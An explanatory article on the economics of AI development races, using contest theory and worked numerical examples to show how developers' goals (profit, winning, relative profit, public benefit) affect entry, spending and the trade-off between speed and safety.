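# How the Goals of AI Developers Affect Who Enters a Development Race and How Hard They Compete

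## What an AI development race is and how economists model one

An AI development race is a competition in which companies, laboratories or governments spend heavily to build a very capable AI system first, or to build the best one. In most economic models of such a race, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most cognitive work at or above human level. Economists analyse these races with tools they first built to study lobbying, lawsuits, sport and patents.

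Suppose two companies compete for the same prize with the same technology and costs, but one wants profit and the other wants to win. The first stops spending when one more dollar would bring in less than a dollar. The second keeps spending past that point until it runs out of money or would expect to make a loss. Each company's chance of winning depends on how much all of them spend, so a developer's goal also changes what its rivals do, and some may decide not to enter.

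### A contest between two developers

*An Introduction to Contests*, a chapter of a Cambridge textbook, defines a contest as a situation in which several agents compete for a prize through costly actions. A contest becomes a race when the developer that finishes first, or with the best product, gains more than those behind it, and the losers do not recover what they spent. A company that trains a model and comes second has already paid for the chips and electricity, whereas a losing bidder in an ordinary auction keeps its money.

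Labs have little reason to race if finishing first brings no advantage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab also bears all the risk that its own research adds, and the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan concedes that real releases fall well short of this ideal because they come with a lag and labs keep some of their research private.

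To turn spending into chances, economists use a contest success function, a formula that takes everyone's spending and returns each participant's probability of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) compare it to a production function, the formula that turns a factory's inputs into output, except that here the output is a probability. Its simplest form is:

chance of winning = own spending ÷ total spending

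If developer A spends 30 and developer B spends 10, A has a 75% chance of winning and B has a 25% chance. The formula is crude because a developer that spends a single cent while nobody else spends anything is certain to win, which is hardly believable for AGI. Some modellers address this by adding a constant to the total to represent the difficulty of the research, but the simple version is enough to show how developers react to one another.

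Suppose the prize is worth 100 and both developers want profit. A expects 75 in winnings less 30 in costs, a profit of 45. B expects 25 less 10, a profit of 15. Each could earn more by changing its spending, and B has more to gain. If B still spends 10, A would profit most by spending about 21.6, which would lower its chance of winning to 68% but raise its expected profit to about 46.8. If A still spends 30, B would profit most by spending about 24.8, which would raise its chance to 45% and its expected profit to about 20.5.

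Economists call these amounts best responses: a best response is the choice that serves a participant best, given what the others are doing. For a prize V and a rival's spending y, the most profitable spending x satisfies

V × y ÷ (x + y)² = 1, which gives x = √(V × y) − y

The left side of the first equation is what one more unit of spending adds to expected winnings, and the right side is what that unit costs.

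Once A moves to 21.6, however, B's best response changes, and then A's changes again. The two can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, where each amount is a best response to the other, so neither developer can do better by changing only its own spending. In this example, both developers spend 25. Each has an even chance of winning and expects a profit of 25. Together they spend half the value of the prize.

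Suppose A instead wants the highest chance of winning and will accept an expected profit of zero, but not a loss. If B spends 25, A can spend up to 75, which gives it a 75% chance of winning, expected winnings of 75 and an expected profit of zero. A's spending has tripled even though the prize and the technology are the same. Spending 25 is then no longer B's best response, because against 75 its most profitable amount is about 11.6.

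### Entry, spending and safety

"Fierce competition" can refer to entry (the number of developers that spend a positive amount on the race), how much each developer spends, or how much they all spend in total. Writers on AI often don't distinguish between these outcomes. "Intensity" can mean either of the two spending measures, and sometimes it means speed.

These quantities may not rise and fall together. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the profit that each of k identical participants can expect from a contest of the type above, which implies that each spends a fraction τ(k − 1) ÷ k² of the prize, as long as τ is below k ÷ (k − 1). Here τ measures how strongly spending affects the result. At τ = 1, each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. At τ = 2, each developer's spending is squared before the shares are calculated, so a developer that spends 30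 against a rival's 10 has a 90% chance of winning instead of 75%. At τ = 0, spending has no effect and all developers have the same chance.

This example keeps the prize at 100 and adds a fixed entry cost of 5, perhaps the price of the smallest useful cluster of chips. The spending figures in the table exclude this cost.

| Contest | Developers that enter | Each spends | All spend |
|---|---|---|---|
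| τ = 1, only two able to enter | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| τ = 1, anyone may enter | 4 | 18.75 | 75 |
| τ = 1.5, anyone may enter | 2 | 37.5 | 75 |

When anyone may enter and τ = 1, four developers can cover the outlay, since each expects 6.25 before paying it. A fifth would reduce that to 4, and all five would lose money. Opening the race to newcomers thus doubles the number of developers, lowers what each one spends and raises total spending by half. When τ = 1.5, two developers expect 12.5 each, but a third would eliminate the profit of all three, so it stays out. This race has half as many developers as the race of four, but each spends twice as much, so total spending is the same. The race of four is therefore more competitive if measured by the number of developers but less competitive if measured by what each one spends.

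Economists also look at rent dissipation, the share of the prize's value that competitors together spend trying to win it. It is 50% in the top row and 75% in the other two. In the classic version of the contest, where each unit of effort costs the same, this share does not depend on the size of the prize, as *Success functions in large contests* (2024) points out. A prize of 200 would double the spending and leave the share unchanged. In that paper's own example, costs rise with the square of effort. The share then grows with the prize, and if the prize is large enough, competitors together spend more than it is worth.

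More spending increases a lab's speed less than proportionally. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its computing power finishes this period in about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short partly because quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace. Computing power also doubles every six months in the model, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches the later stages. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and does not offer it as an estimate for any real lab.

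Developers also choose what share of their effort goes to safety, and that share can change independently of everything in the table. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that the race becomes riskier as the number of firms grows.

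For example, suppose an industry has 75 units of spending to divide between speed and safety. If two developers have 37.5 each and put 40% into safety, they spend 30 on safety in total. If four developers have 18.75 each and put in 20%, they spend 15. The percentages are invented, and the model implies only that the share spent on safety falls as the number of developers rises. Total spending is the same in both cases and spending per developer is halved in the second, but safety spending is halved too, so the race with fewer, bigger spenders is safer in this example.

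Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, if the industry's total hazard at a given level of research does not depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab brings its own hazard, each lab's research share can fall as labs join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Labs in this model do not choose what share of their computing power goes to safety; Gan fixes it at 5% in the baseline. The danger comes from speed, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research to build up before the most capable systems arrive.

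This seems to contradict the simple contest, in which a developer spends less when it has more rivals. The two models differ in what a developer gives up to go faster. In the simple contest it gives up money, which it would rather keep when more rivals reduce its chance of winning. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the developer has already committed its resources and gives up safety, whose benefit it shares with all its rivals. Whether many competitors make for fierce competition depends a good deal on which model better describes AI companies.

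A developer that has entered the race must still decide when to release what it has built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also calls this decision "entry", though "deployment" is clearer. In the paper's model, competition can push two firms to release before they have tested enough. It can also make them delay, when each firm waits in the hope of learning from the other's mishaps.

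### Does the winner take all?

Many models of AI races assume that the race is winner-take-all, meaning one developer gets the whole prize and the others get nothing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly winner-take-all, and lists the rewards of being first as market share, the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards. These rewards are large, but they fall short of the whole prize, because a company with the second-largest market share still has customers.

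The assumption matters less for some developers than for others. The Cambridge chapter notes that a contest success function can be read in two ways. A result of 75% can mean a three-in-four chance of winning the whole prize or a guaranteed three-quarters share of it. A developer that wants profit and does not mind risk expects 75% of the prize's value either way, so it spends the same amount. The chapter warns that the two readings can lead to different results in contests that run over time, where a contestant may go bankrupt. Even in a one-time contest, the difference matters much more to a developer that wants to win, because a divided market may have no winner in the sense it cares about.

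Choi and colleagues give four reasons why AI might favour whoever moves first. Users' prompts and corrections improve a model, which attracts more users. A lab with a better internal model can use it to program the next one faster, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. Customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits and become part of their daily work. And as the most advanced models become more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. In their own model, however, the first firm to deploy gets a larger share of the market rather than all of it, and a safe follower still earns something.

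There are doubts about these mechanisms. Choi and colleagues cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data loop weakens when rivals can obtain the same data or when a model soon stops learning from more of it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A wiki entry on the paper, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, notes their evidence that rivals undercut each other's prices towards cost and that a new entrant reached the top in 17 months. If a latecomer can catch up that quickly, first place is worth less than the assumption implies. Still, Korinek and Vipra see a risk that the market will tip towards one or a few firms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also expects pressure towards concentration to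 grow, despite early signs of a lively market.

On this evidence, "winner takes more" describes the market for AI products better than "winner takes all". "Winner takes all" may still hold for AGI, but the case for it depends heavily on the intelligence feedback loop, in which a lead in AI speeds up research enough that the lead keeps growing and nobody catches up. Several companies may end up selling AGI if rivals can copy or rediscover each advance within months.

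### From patent races to AI races

The models draw on contest theory and research on patents. In contest theory, Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that firms spend most of a monopoly's profit competing for it, and in 1980 he introduced the contest success function. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the patent research to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), who asked how the number of firms affects the intensity and speed of research when each firm makes a single investment decision. Later in the 1980s, Fudenberg and his co-authors, and Harris and Vickers, modeled firms that could observe one another's progress, so a firm that fell behind might overtake the leader or become discouraged.

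Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied the idea to AI in 2016. In their model, teams decide once and for all how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues added market structure to that kind of model. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, lets two firms advance until each stops for good, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* they can pause and start again. Unlike the patent-race models, the AI models include a disaster that strikes every competitor, whoever caused it. The firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers want profit and lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note in a footnote that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of society's losses.

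## The goals a developer may pursue

A developer's goal is the quantity it tries to maximize. This is separate from the prize, which is what the winner receives, and from the developer's beliefs about what the prize is worth and how much its own spending will help. If the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's papers had a goal other than profit, the race could be different even with the same technology and prize.

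The table defines six goals. In the formulas, p is the developer's chance of winning, V is what winning is worth to that developer, and C is what it spends.

| Goal | Quantity the developer maximises | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | p × V − C | None |
| Winning while breaking even | p | p × V − C must not fall below zero |
| Winning within a budget | p | C must not exceed the budget |
| Relative profit | Own expected profit − average expected profit of rivals | None |
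| Avoiding a rival's victory | p × V − q × D − C, where q is the chance that a rival wins and D is the harm the developer expects from that | None |
| Public benefit | s × S − h × H − everyone's spending, where s is the chance that somebody builds a safe AGI, S is its value to everyone, h is the chance of disaster and H is the harm to everyone | None |

A developer with either of the two winning goals is a win maximiser. Money matters to it only because it limits how hard the developer can compete. For a developer that fears a rival's victory, D might be a lost market or a hostile government with a decisive weapon. Some race models include a scale for this fear, called enmity.

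The formula for public benefit does not contain p. A developer that held this goal strictly would care who built AGI only if its own victory would make the result safer or spread the gains more widely. It would also count its rivals' spending as a loss to the public, because chips and engineers used in the race cannot do other work.

### One developer and no rival

The difference between wanting profit and wanting to win is easiest to see when a developer has nobody to race against. Suppose that a developer which buys x units of research has this chance of success:

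chance of success = 0.45 × x ÷ (1 + x)

The 0.45 is the maximum chance of success, however much a developer spends. The 1 represents the difficulty of the research, and a developer that buys one unit reaches half the maximum. Each unit costs 0.05 and the prize is worth 1, so the chance of success is also the developer's expected winnings.

| Units bought | Chance of success | Cost | Expected profit | Marginal return | Average return |
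|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.113 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.360 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.018 | 0.090 |
| 8 | 0.400 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.050 |

The marginal return is how much expected winnings rise per unit when a developer spends slightly more. The average return is expected winnings divided by the number of units. A profit maximiser spends until the marginal return falls to the cost of a unit, 0.05, which happens at two units. A win maximiser that must break even spends until the average return falls to that cost, which happens at eight units. Its last six units cost 0.30 and raise its chance of success by only 0.10. The developer therefore loses 0.20 on them, which cancels the profit from the first two.

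A win maximiser's behaviour depends on its budget. With 0.10 to spend, it buys two units and is indistinguishable from a profit maximiser. With 0.60, it buys twelve, which gives it about a 0.415 chance of winning and an expected loss of about 0.185. Only a developer whose backers will accept such a loss can spend this much.

If a is the ceiling, b the difficulty and c the cost of a unit, the stopping points are

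profit maximiser: x = √(a × b × V ÷ c) − b

win maximiser that must break even: x = a × V ÷ c − b

Both amounts fall to zero when the prize is worth about 0.11, because even the first unit then does not cover its cost. A developer that wants to win but has to cover its costs will therefore not compete for a nearly worthless prize, though it might if someone else were funding it.

A developer that maximises relative profit or fears a rival's victory acts as a profit maximiser when it has no rivals, because it has nobody to compare itself with or fear.

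### Inferring a goal from spending

An outsider who sees this developer buy eight units can't tell from the purchase alone that it wants to win and will give up all its profit to do so. A profit maximiser that valued the prize at 9 instead of 1 would also buy eight, because at that point the marginal return is 0.0056 × 9, or 0.05. It would expect a profit of 3.2. A developer that wanted public benefit, saw no danger and put the value of AGI to everyone at 9 would buy eight as well. Anyone who expects AGI to be worth trillions of dollars can spend enormous sums and still be seeking profit.

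Hostility to a rival can also make a contestant compete as if the prize were larger. In *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) let each of two contestants add r times the other's payoff to its own. If r is −1, a contestant maximises relative profit, which is its own payoff minus its rival's. It cannot control what its rival spends, so the rival's payoff affects its choices only through the rival's chance of winning, which is 1 − p, where p is the contestant's own chance. Milchtaich and Zahojay conclude that caring about the rival has the same effect as multiplying one's own chance of winning by 1 − r, which is 2 when r is −1. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, two relative-profit maximisers would each spend 50, the same as two profit maximisers competing for a prize of 200.

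Fear of a rival's victory also makes a developer act as though the prize were larger. If somebody must win, a developer that would suffer a loss of D from any rival's victory acts as though the prize were V + D, however many rivals it has. Concern for relative profit has less effect when there are more rivals, because each rival's profit is a smaller part of the average. A developer that maximises relative profit acts as though the prize were 1.5 times as large if it has two rivals, but only 1.11 times as large if it has nine.

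These equivalences weaken if everyone might fail, because extra spending then raises a developer's own chance of success by more than it lowers its rival's. For example, if the difficulty is 1 and the rival has bought one unit, extra spending lowers the rival's chance by half as much as it raises the developer's own. A developer that mainly wants to stop a rival therefore has less reason to spend when AGI is hard to build and the rival is doing little.

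Mistaken beliefs can also drive up spending. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) studies contestants who overestimate how much their effort affects the result. As they become more overconfident, they spend more up to a point that depends on the number of contestants, then less. More overconfidence always brings in more entrants. It can also lead contestants to spend more in total than the prize is worth, so even spending this extreme does not prove that anyone was willing to win at a loss.

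The most direct evidence that a developer had a goal other than profit would be that it kept spending after an extra unit of spending was worth less to it in expected profit than it cost. To show this, an outsider would need to know how much that unit raised the developer's chance of winning and how much the developer valued the prize. Economists struggle to get comparable figures even for ordinary businesses. Armstrong and Huck (2010), in *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms*, point out that researchers can rarely observe marginal costs and often infer them from prices by assuming that firms maximise profit, which makes that assumption hard to test. They cite one exception, Levitt's 2008 study of a firm that supplied bagels and doughnuts to businesses. The firm's costs were known and it predicted demand extremely well, yet its prices, which were set by a trained economist, were apparently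 too low to maximise profit.

A developer's response to a change may reveal more about its goal than its level of spending does. Suppose three developers have each bought eight units: a win maximiser that must break even, a profit maximiser that values the prize at 9, and a win maximiser with a budget of 0.40. If bad news halves the value of the prize, the break-even win maximiser cuts its purchases to 3.5 units, the profit maximiser cuts to about 5.4, and the one with a budget still buys eight. Goals are harder to infer this way in practice because news about the prize may also change how much investors will provide, so the budget may not stay fixed.

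A developer that wants public benefit should respond differently to a trustworthy rival than a profit maximiser would. Suppose a rival with the same technology has already bought eight units, and success depends on the combined total in the usual way. A public-benefit developer that values AGI at 9 buys nothing, because its first unit would add only as much public value as it costs. A profit maximiser that expects a prize of 9 buys 18 units, because it gains both by making success more likely and by taking the rival's chance of winning.

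Relative-profit maximisers should also accept some trades that profit maximisers refuse. A developer with one rival might be able to give up 1 unit of profit to reduce its rival's profit by 2, perhaps by buying chips it does not need, which would improve its relative profit by 1. However, a profit maximiser would do the same if it expected weakening the rival to raise its own profits later, so a single hostile act does not prove that a developer is maximising relative profit either.

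### A founder, a nonprofit parent and a state

The definitions give each developer a single goal, but the people at a real developer want different things. A developer's spending depends on the goal of whoever controls the budget.

A company's founder may own a tenth of the shares but hold most of the votes. The founder then gets a tenth of any profit and bears a tenth of any loss. If winning would also give the founder personal satisfaction worth 0.8, the founder gets all of that satisfaction but pays only a tenth of the cost of each extra unit, so the company acts as though the prize were 1 + 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 9. It buys eight units, which leaves its shareholders with no expected profit at the true prize of 1. If the founder owned the whole company, the same satisfaction would raise the prize only to 1.8, and the company would buy about three units.

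This founder is not strictly a win maximiser, because beyond some point further spending would not be worth it to the founder. But the other shareholders would see little difference. They cannot outvote the founder, though they can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, which may eventually impose a budget.

Evidence about a founder's goal may have to come from outside the company's financial accounts. Armstrong and Huck use the merger of two drug companies, Genzyme and Novazyme, to show that a manager may care about a product beyond the profit it makes. Both companies were researching treatments for the same rare disease, and the main worry was that without competition the merged company would take longer to find one. The United States Federal Trade Commission approved the merger in 2004, partly because the merged company's proposed chief executive had two children with the disease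 and might not have wanted any delay.

A developer with a nonprofit parent may have public benefit as its formal goal while it raises money from investors who want a return. It matters whether the parent can replace the managers or stop a product. Even if it can, the developer's conduct still depends heavily on what the parent's directors believe about rivals. Directors who think AGI would be much safer in their own hands have a public-benefit reason to win, and may treat revenue only as a way to pay for research. Their company would then behave much like a win maximiser that must break even. If they trust a rival as much as themselves, they have a reason to slow down or help it. Public benefit is also much harder to measure than profit, which leaves managers more room to pursue their own aims.

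The break-even constraint describes a state poorly, because a state has no shareholders to satisfy and spends within a budget. It may also care more about whether a rival state wins than about revenue. "Public benefit" is ambiguous for a state too, because it depends on whose benefit the government counts. A government that counts only its own citizens may regard even a perfectly safe foreign AGI as a serious loss, while one that counts everyone would not.

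A state laboratory may also have a different goal from the state's. *Incentive schemes as strategic variables* (1995) examines a market with one public and one private company. The government can improve welfare by rewarding the public company's manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. An observer who looked only at the manager's conduct might wrongly conclude that the government wanted revenue.

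### Owners who choose aggressive managers

The founder in the example overspends at the other shareholders' expense. Owners who care only about profit may also want a manager who cares about something else, because the manager's goals affect how rivals behave. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyses two firms, each with an owner and a manager. The owners first decide how much of their manager's pay depends on profit and how much on sales revenue. The managers then learn market conditions and each other's contracts, and decide how much to produce.

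A manager who is rewarded for sales treats production as cheaper than it is and produces more. The rival's manager expects this and produces less, since extra output would push the price down further. The first firm gains from its rival's lower output. Armstrong and Huck report that John Vickers had made a similar argument in 1985, showing that a firm facing profit maximisers can earn more, in absolute as well as relative terms, if its manager cares about relative profit.

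In the example below, the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to make.

| What the managers maximise | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, at both firms | 400 | 400 |
| Relative profit at firm 1, profit at firm 2 | 450 | 225 |
| The mixture of profit and sales that each owner would choose | 288 | 288 |
| Relative profit, at both firms | 0 | 0 |

When both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units. If firm 1's owner rewards its manager for relative profit instead, the manager makes 30 units whatever firm 2 does, and a profit-maximising firm 2 does best by making 15. Firm 1's owner then earns 450 instead of 400. But firm 2's owner can also change its manager's reward. In Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium, each owner puts a weight of 0.7 on profit and 0.3 on sales, and both owners earn less than if both managers had maximised profit.

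The argument depends on the rival's manager knowing about the contract and reacting to it. If the contract is secret, the owner bears the cost of overproduction and the rival does not cut its output. Fershtman and Judd think managers would eventually learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings. That is plausible in a market that lasts for decades, but less so in a race that might end in a few years. An AI company can announce that it will do whatever it takes to win, but rivals have little reason to believe the announcement if the company's managers are privately judged on profit.

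The incentives owners choose for their managers also depend on how firms compete. If firms sell different products and compete on price, a firm that raises its price encourages its rival to do the same. Owners then want less aggressive managers, and Fershtman and Judd find that owners reward them for restraint in sales. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also finds that when owners choose their managers' incentives, competition in quantities becomes fiercer, while competition on price moves closer to collusion.

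A simple AI contest fits neither pattern exactly. In the earlier contest between two equal developers, A and B, for a prize of 100, each expects a profit of 25. If A's owner commits it to spending 75, B cuts its spending to 11.6, as before, but A's expected profit also falls to 11.6. While B stays in the race, no commitment earns A more than 25. However, if entry costs 5, A can keep B out by committing to spend a little over 60. A then wins the whole prize and makes almost 35 after the entry cost, compared with 20 if both enter. In this contest, an aggressive goal helps a profit-seeking owner only if it stops an equal rival from entering.

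The case for aggressive managers is also weaker when many firms compete. Each firm's output then has little effect on any one rival, so an owner gains little by trying to deter rivals. In the market in the table, each owner puts a weight of about 0.87 on profit when there are ten firms and 0.985 when there are a hundred. A monopolist has no rivals to influence and wants only profit. This reason for departing from profit therefore applies mainly to industries with a few large firms, which fairly describes frontier AI.

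Fershtman and Judd also assume that owners do not know exactly what the market will look like. If they did, they could order a fixed level of output, and both would prefer the ordinary profit-maximising amounts. Aggressive incentives become convincing when owners need managers who can respond to events. AI owners face uncertainty about their market, but Fershtman and Judd find that uncertainty about costs makes incentives depart less from profit when the firms' costs do not move together.

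### Competition that favours relative profit

An aggressive goal can spread without anyone choosing it. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists could treat firms as profit maximisers because firms that did not maximise profit would lose resources and shrink. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that this argument can fail when firms have market power. A firm may reduce its own profit and chance of survival but harm its competitors more, which makes it more likely to survive than they are.

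In the contest for a prize of 100, suppose A raises its spending from 25 to 30 while B stays at 25. A's expected profit falls from 25 to about 24.5, and B's falls to about 20.5. A now expects less profit than before, but more than B. If investors and staff move to the more profitable company, they move to A. The pressure to spend more continues until both developers spend 50 and neither expects any profit. At that point, a developer that spent either more or less than its rival would expect less profit than its rival.

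Hehenkamp and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, call behaviour of this kind evolutionarily stable, meaning that once every contestant adopts it, none can gain an advantage over the rest by deviating. They find that such behaviour differs from the Nash equilibrium and may lead contestants to spend more in total than the prize is worth. That can happen when spending has a stronger effect on the result. With τ = 1.5 and a prize of 100, two developers would each spend 75 and expect to lose 25. A developer that dropped out would avoid this loss, but its rival would win the prize for 75 and finish 25 ahead.

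Selection can act on developers' goals as well as their spending. In *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* (2008), contestants choose their spending rationally, given their preferences, and selection determines which preferences survive. The surviving preferences give negative weight to rivals' payoffs, and contestants who hold them are as aggressive as contestants whose spending evolves directly. Imitation can have a similar effect. Armstrong and Huck explain that firms which copy their most profitable competitor reach the same outcome as firms that maximise relative profit, even if none of them thinks about harming a rival.

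More ordinary pressures can also lead a developer to pursue relative profit. Armstrong and Huck cite Gibbons and Murphy, who found in 1990 that chief executives were more likely to get a pay rise and keep their jobs when their own firm did well, and less likely when the rest of the industry did well. Armstrong and Huck also suggest that people who reach the top of large firms may be unusually competitive to begin with.

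Selection for relative profit requires a firm to have a noticeable effect on its competitors. In a market with hundreds of small firms, one that gives up profit to hurt the others mostly hurts itself, and Friedman's argument becomes much stronger. Whoever decides which firms survive, or which to copy, must also be comparing firms within the same market. Armstrong and Huck describe a model by Schlag in which firms imitate the best performer in a separate market instead of their own best rival. Harming a rival then no longer makes a firm look better by comparison, and firms move back towards the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Likewise, investors who compare an AI developer with companies in other industries give it less reason to damage other AI developers.

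Selection also takes time. Armstrong and Huck note that failing firms can take years to leave a market, and that the farming methods known as the "new husbandry" spread through England and France at about a mile a year. AI companies copy one another much faster, but a race for AGI may happen only once, with no later rounds in which the survivors could multiply. Friedman himself allowed that a firm that did not maximise its returns could survive with outside resources. A developer with patient investors or a government behind it can therefore pursue almost any of the six goals for as long as the funding lasts.

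## How goals decide which developers enter

The 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman takes the number of teams as given. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018, published in *AI and Society* in 2020), Naudé and Dimitri wanted to explain that number and find out how a government could change it. Their proposals include taxes, public procurement and a second prize for a lesser AI. In their model, a developer's goal can also determine whether its rivals enter. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, still describe the importance of teams' goals as a crucial insight from their modelling.

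In the 2018 model, two developers decide at the same time how much research to buy. A developer that buys x units has this chance of building the dominant AGI:

chance of winning = a × x ÷ (b + total spending)

Total spending here means the combined number of units the two developers buy, and the prize is worth 1. The earlier example used the same formula for a lone developer that bought two or eight units.

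As before, a is the highest chance the developer could reach, b is the difficulty of the research, and c is the cost of a unit. All three can differ between developers. One with better researchers might have a higher a, and one with cheaper chips might have a lower c. Both developers may fail, which cannot happen in the simplest contest.

### A win maximiser without rivals

Naudé and Dimitri first assume that both developers are win maximisers that must break even. A developer breaks even as long as its expected winnings cover its costs:

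a × x ÷ (b + total spending) ≥ c × x

Dividing both sides by x and rearranging gives

total spending ≤ a ÷ c − b

Naudé and Dimitri call the right-hand side the competition coefficient. It limits the developers' combined spending, however they split it. A developer with a coefficient of 8 can afford to take part as long as the two developers together buy no more than 8 units. If it wants to win, it buys 8 units minus whatever its rival buys, or nothing if its rival has already bought 8.

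Suppose the stronger developer has a = 0.45 and the weaker has a = 0.35. Both have b = 1 and c = 0.05, so their coefficients are 8 and 6. If each starts with three units, the total of 6 is the weaker developer's limit, but the stronger one can buy two more, bringing the total to 8. Each of the weaker developer's units now costs 0.05 and brings in only about 0.039, so it cuts back from three units to one. The stronger developer then expands to seven, which exceeds the weaker one's limit of 6. The weaker developer leaves, and the stronger one buys its eighth unit.

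Under Naudé and Dimitri's Proposition 1, if one developer has the highest coefficient and it is above zero, that developer enters alone and spends up to its limit. If no coefficient is above zero, nobody enters. The entrant's chance of success is a − b × c, or 0.40 in the example.

If it were alone in the race, the weaker developer could have bought six units and had a 0.30 chance of success without expecting a loss. It stays out because the stronger developer will give up all its profit for a better chance of winning. The stronger developer is then the only entrant, and it spends until it expects no profit.

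### A profit maximiser leaves room for a rival

Now suppose the stronger developer wants profit, so it stops where its marginal return equals the cost of a unit. If its rival buys y units, it buys

x = √(a × (b + y) ÷ c) − (b + y)

or nothing if this is negative. With no rival, it buys two units, as in the earlier example. The weaker developer can afford to take part in any race with a total below 6, so it enters.

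If the weaker developer wants to win, it keeps buying until the total is 6. The stronger developer's formula then determines how they divide that total. Adding b + y to both sides of the formula gives b + 6 = √(9 × (b + y)). With b = 1, this becomes 7² = 9 × (1 + y), so the weaker developer buys about 4.44 units and the stronger one buys about 1.56. The weaker developer is more than twice as likely to win, although the stronger one has better technology.

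This is the second case of Naudé and Dimitri's Proposition 2. In the first case, the weaker developer stays out because its coefficient is no higher than the amount the stronger one would buy without a rival. In this example, the weaker developer stays out if its coefficient is 2 or less, which corresponds to a value of a no higher than 0.15. A win-maximising leader would keep out any rival with the same b and c but a value of a below 0.45. The leader's goal therefore decides whether a rival with a value between 0.15 and 0.45 enters, while a rival below that range stays out either way.

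Naudé and Dimitri reverse this result at the end of their section on related literature, where they write that more developers compete if the strongest maximises its chance of success rather than its profit. They write the opposite in their conclusion, and the algebra supports that later statement. A lone profit maximiser buys √(a × b ÷ c) − b units, and a lone win maximiser buys a ÷ c − b. The first amount is smaller whenever b is less than a ÷ c, as it is for any developer that can break even. A profit maximiser therefore never keeps out more rivals than a win maximiser with the same technology would, and often keeps out fewer.

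### The four combinations of goals

The table applies Naudé and Dimitri's formulas to the two invented developers above, including the case in which both want profit. Naudé and Dimitri do not work through that case or give a numerical example.

| Stronger developer wants | Weaker developer wants | Stronger buys | Weaker buys | Total | Stronger's chance | Weaker's chance | Chance that someone succeeds |
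|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To win | To win | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| To win | Profit | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Profit | To win | 1.56 | 4.44 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Profit | Profit | 2.24 | 1.52 | 3.76 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

In this example, total spending is highest in the races with one entrant and lowest in the race between two profit maximisers. If total spending measures how fierce a race is, the fiercest race has only one competitor.

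The weaker developer's goal affects how much it buys but not whether it enters. Marginal and average returns are the same for the first unit, so if that unit is worth buying for profit, it also breaks even. A profit maximiser and a win maximiser with the same technology therefore enter under the same conditions.

The chance that someone succeeds is almost the same in the last two rows, even though total spending is much higher when the weaker developer wants to win. In that race, the weaker developer buys about three-quarters of the research, but its research can never give it more than a 0.35 chance of success. Much of its extra spending lowers a better-equipped rival's chance of winning without making AGI more likely.

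Other goals can bring the weaker developer into a race it would otherwise avoid. When the stronger developer has bought eight units, the weaker one's first unit costs about 0.011 more than it brings in. But that unit also lowers the stronger developer's chance of winning by about 0.044, so it is worth buying if the weaker developer would lose more than 0.25, a quarter of the prize, from its rival's victory. If it would lose 0.5, it buys about 1.6 units. A relative-profit maximiser also enters, because with one rival it treats the rival's prize as a loss of 1.

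A weaker developer that wanted public benefit would stay out if AGI would be equally good for the public whoever built it. Its first unit would raise its own chance of success by about 0.039 but lower the stronger developer's by 0.044. Entering would therefore make success less likely overall, however valuable AGI might be.

### More than two developers

Naudé and Dimitri extend Proposition 1 to any number of win maximisers. The developer with the highest coefficient still enters alone, unless others have the same coefficient.

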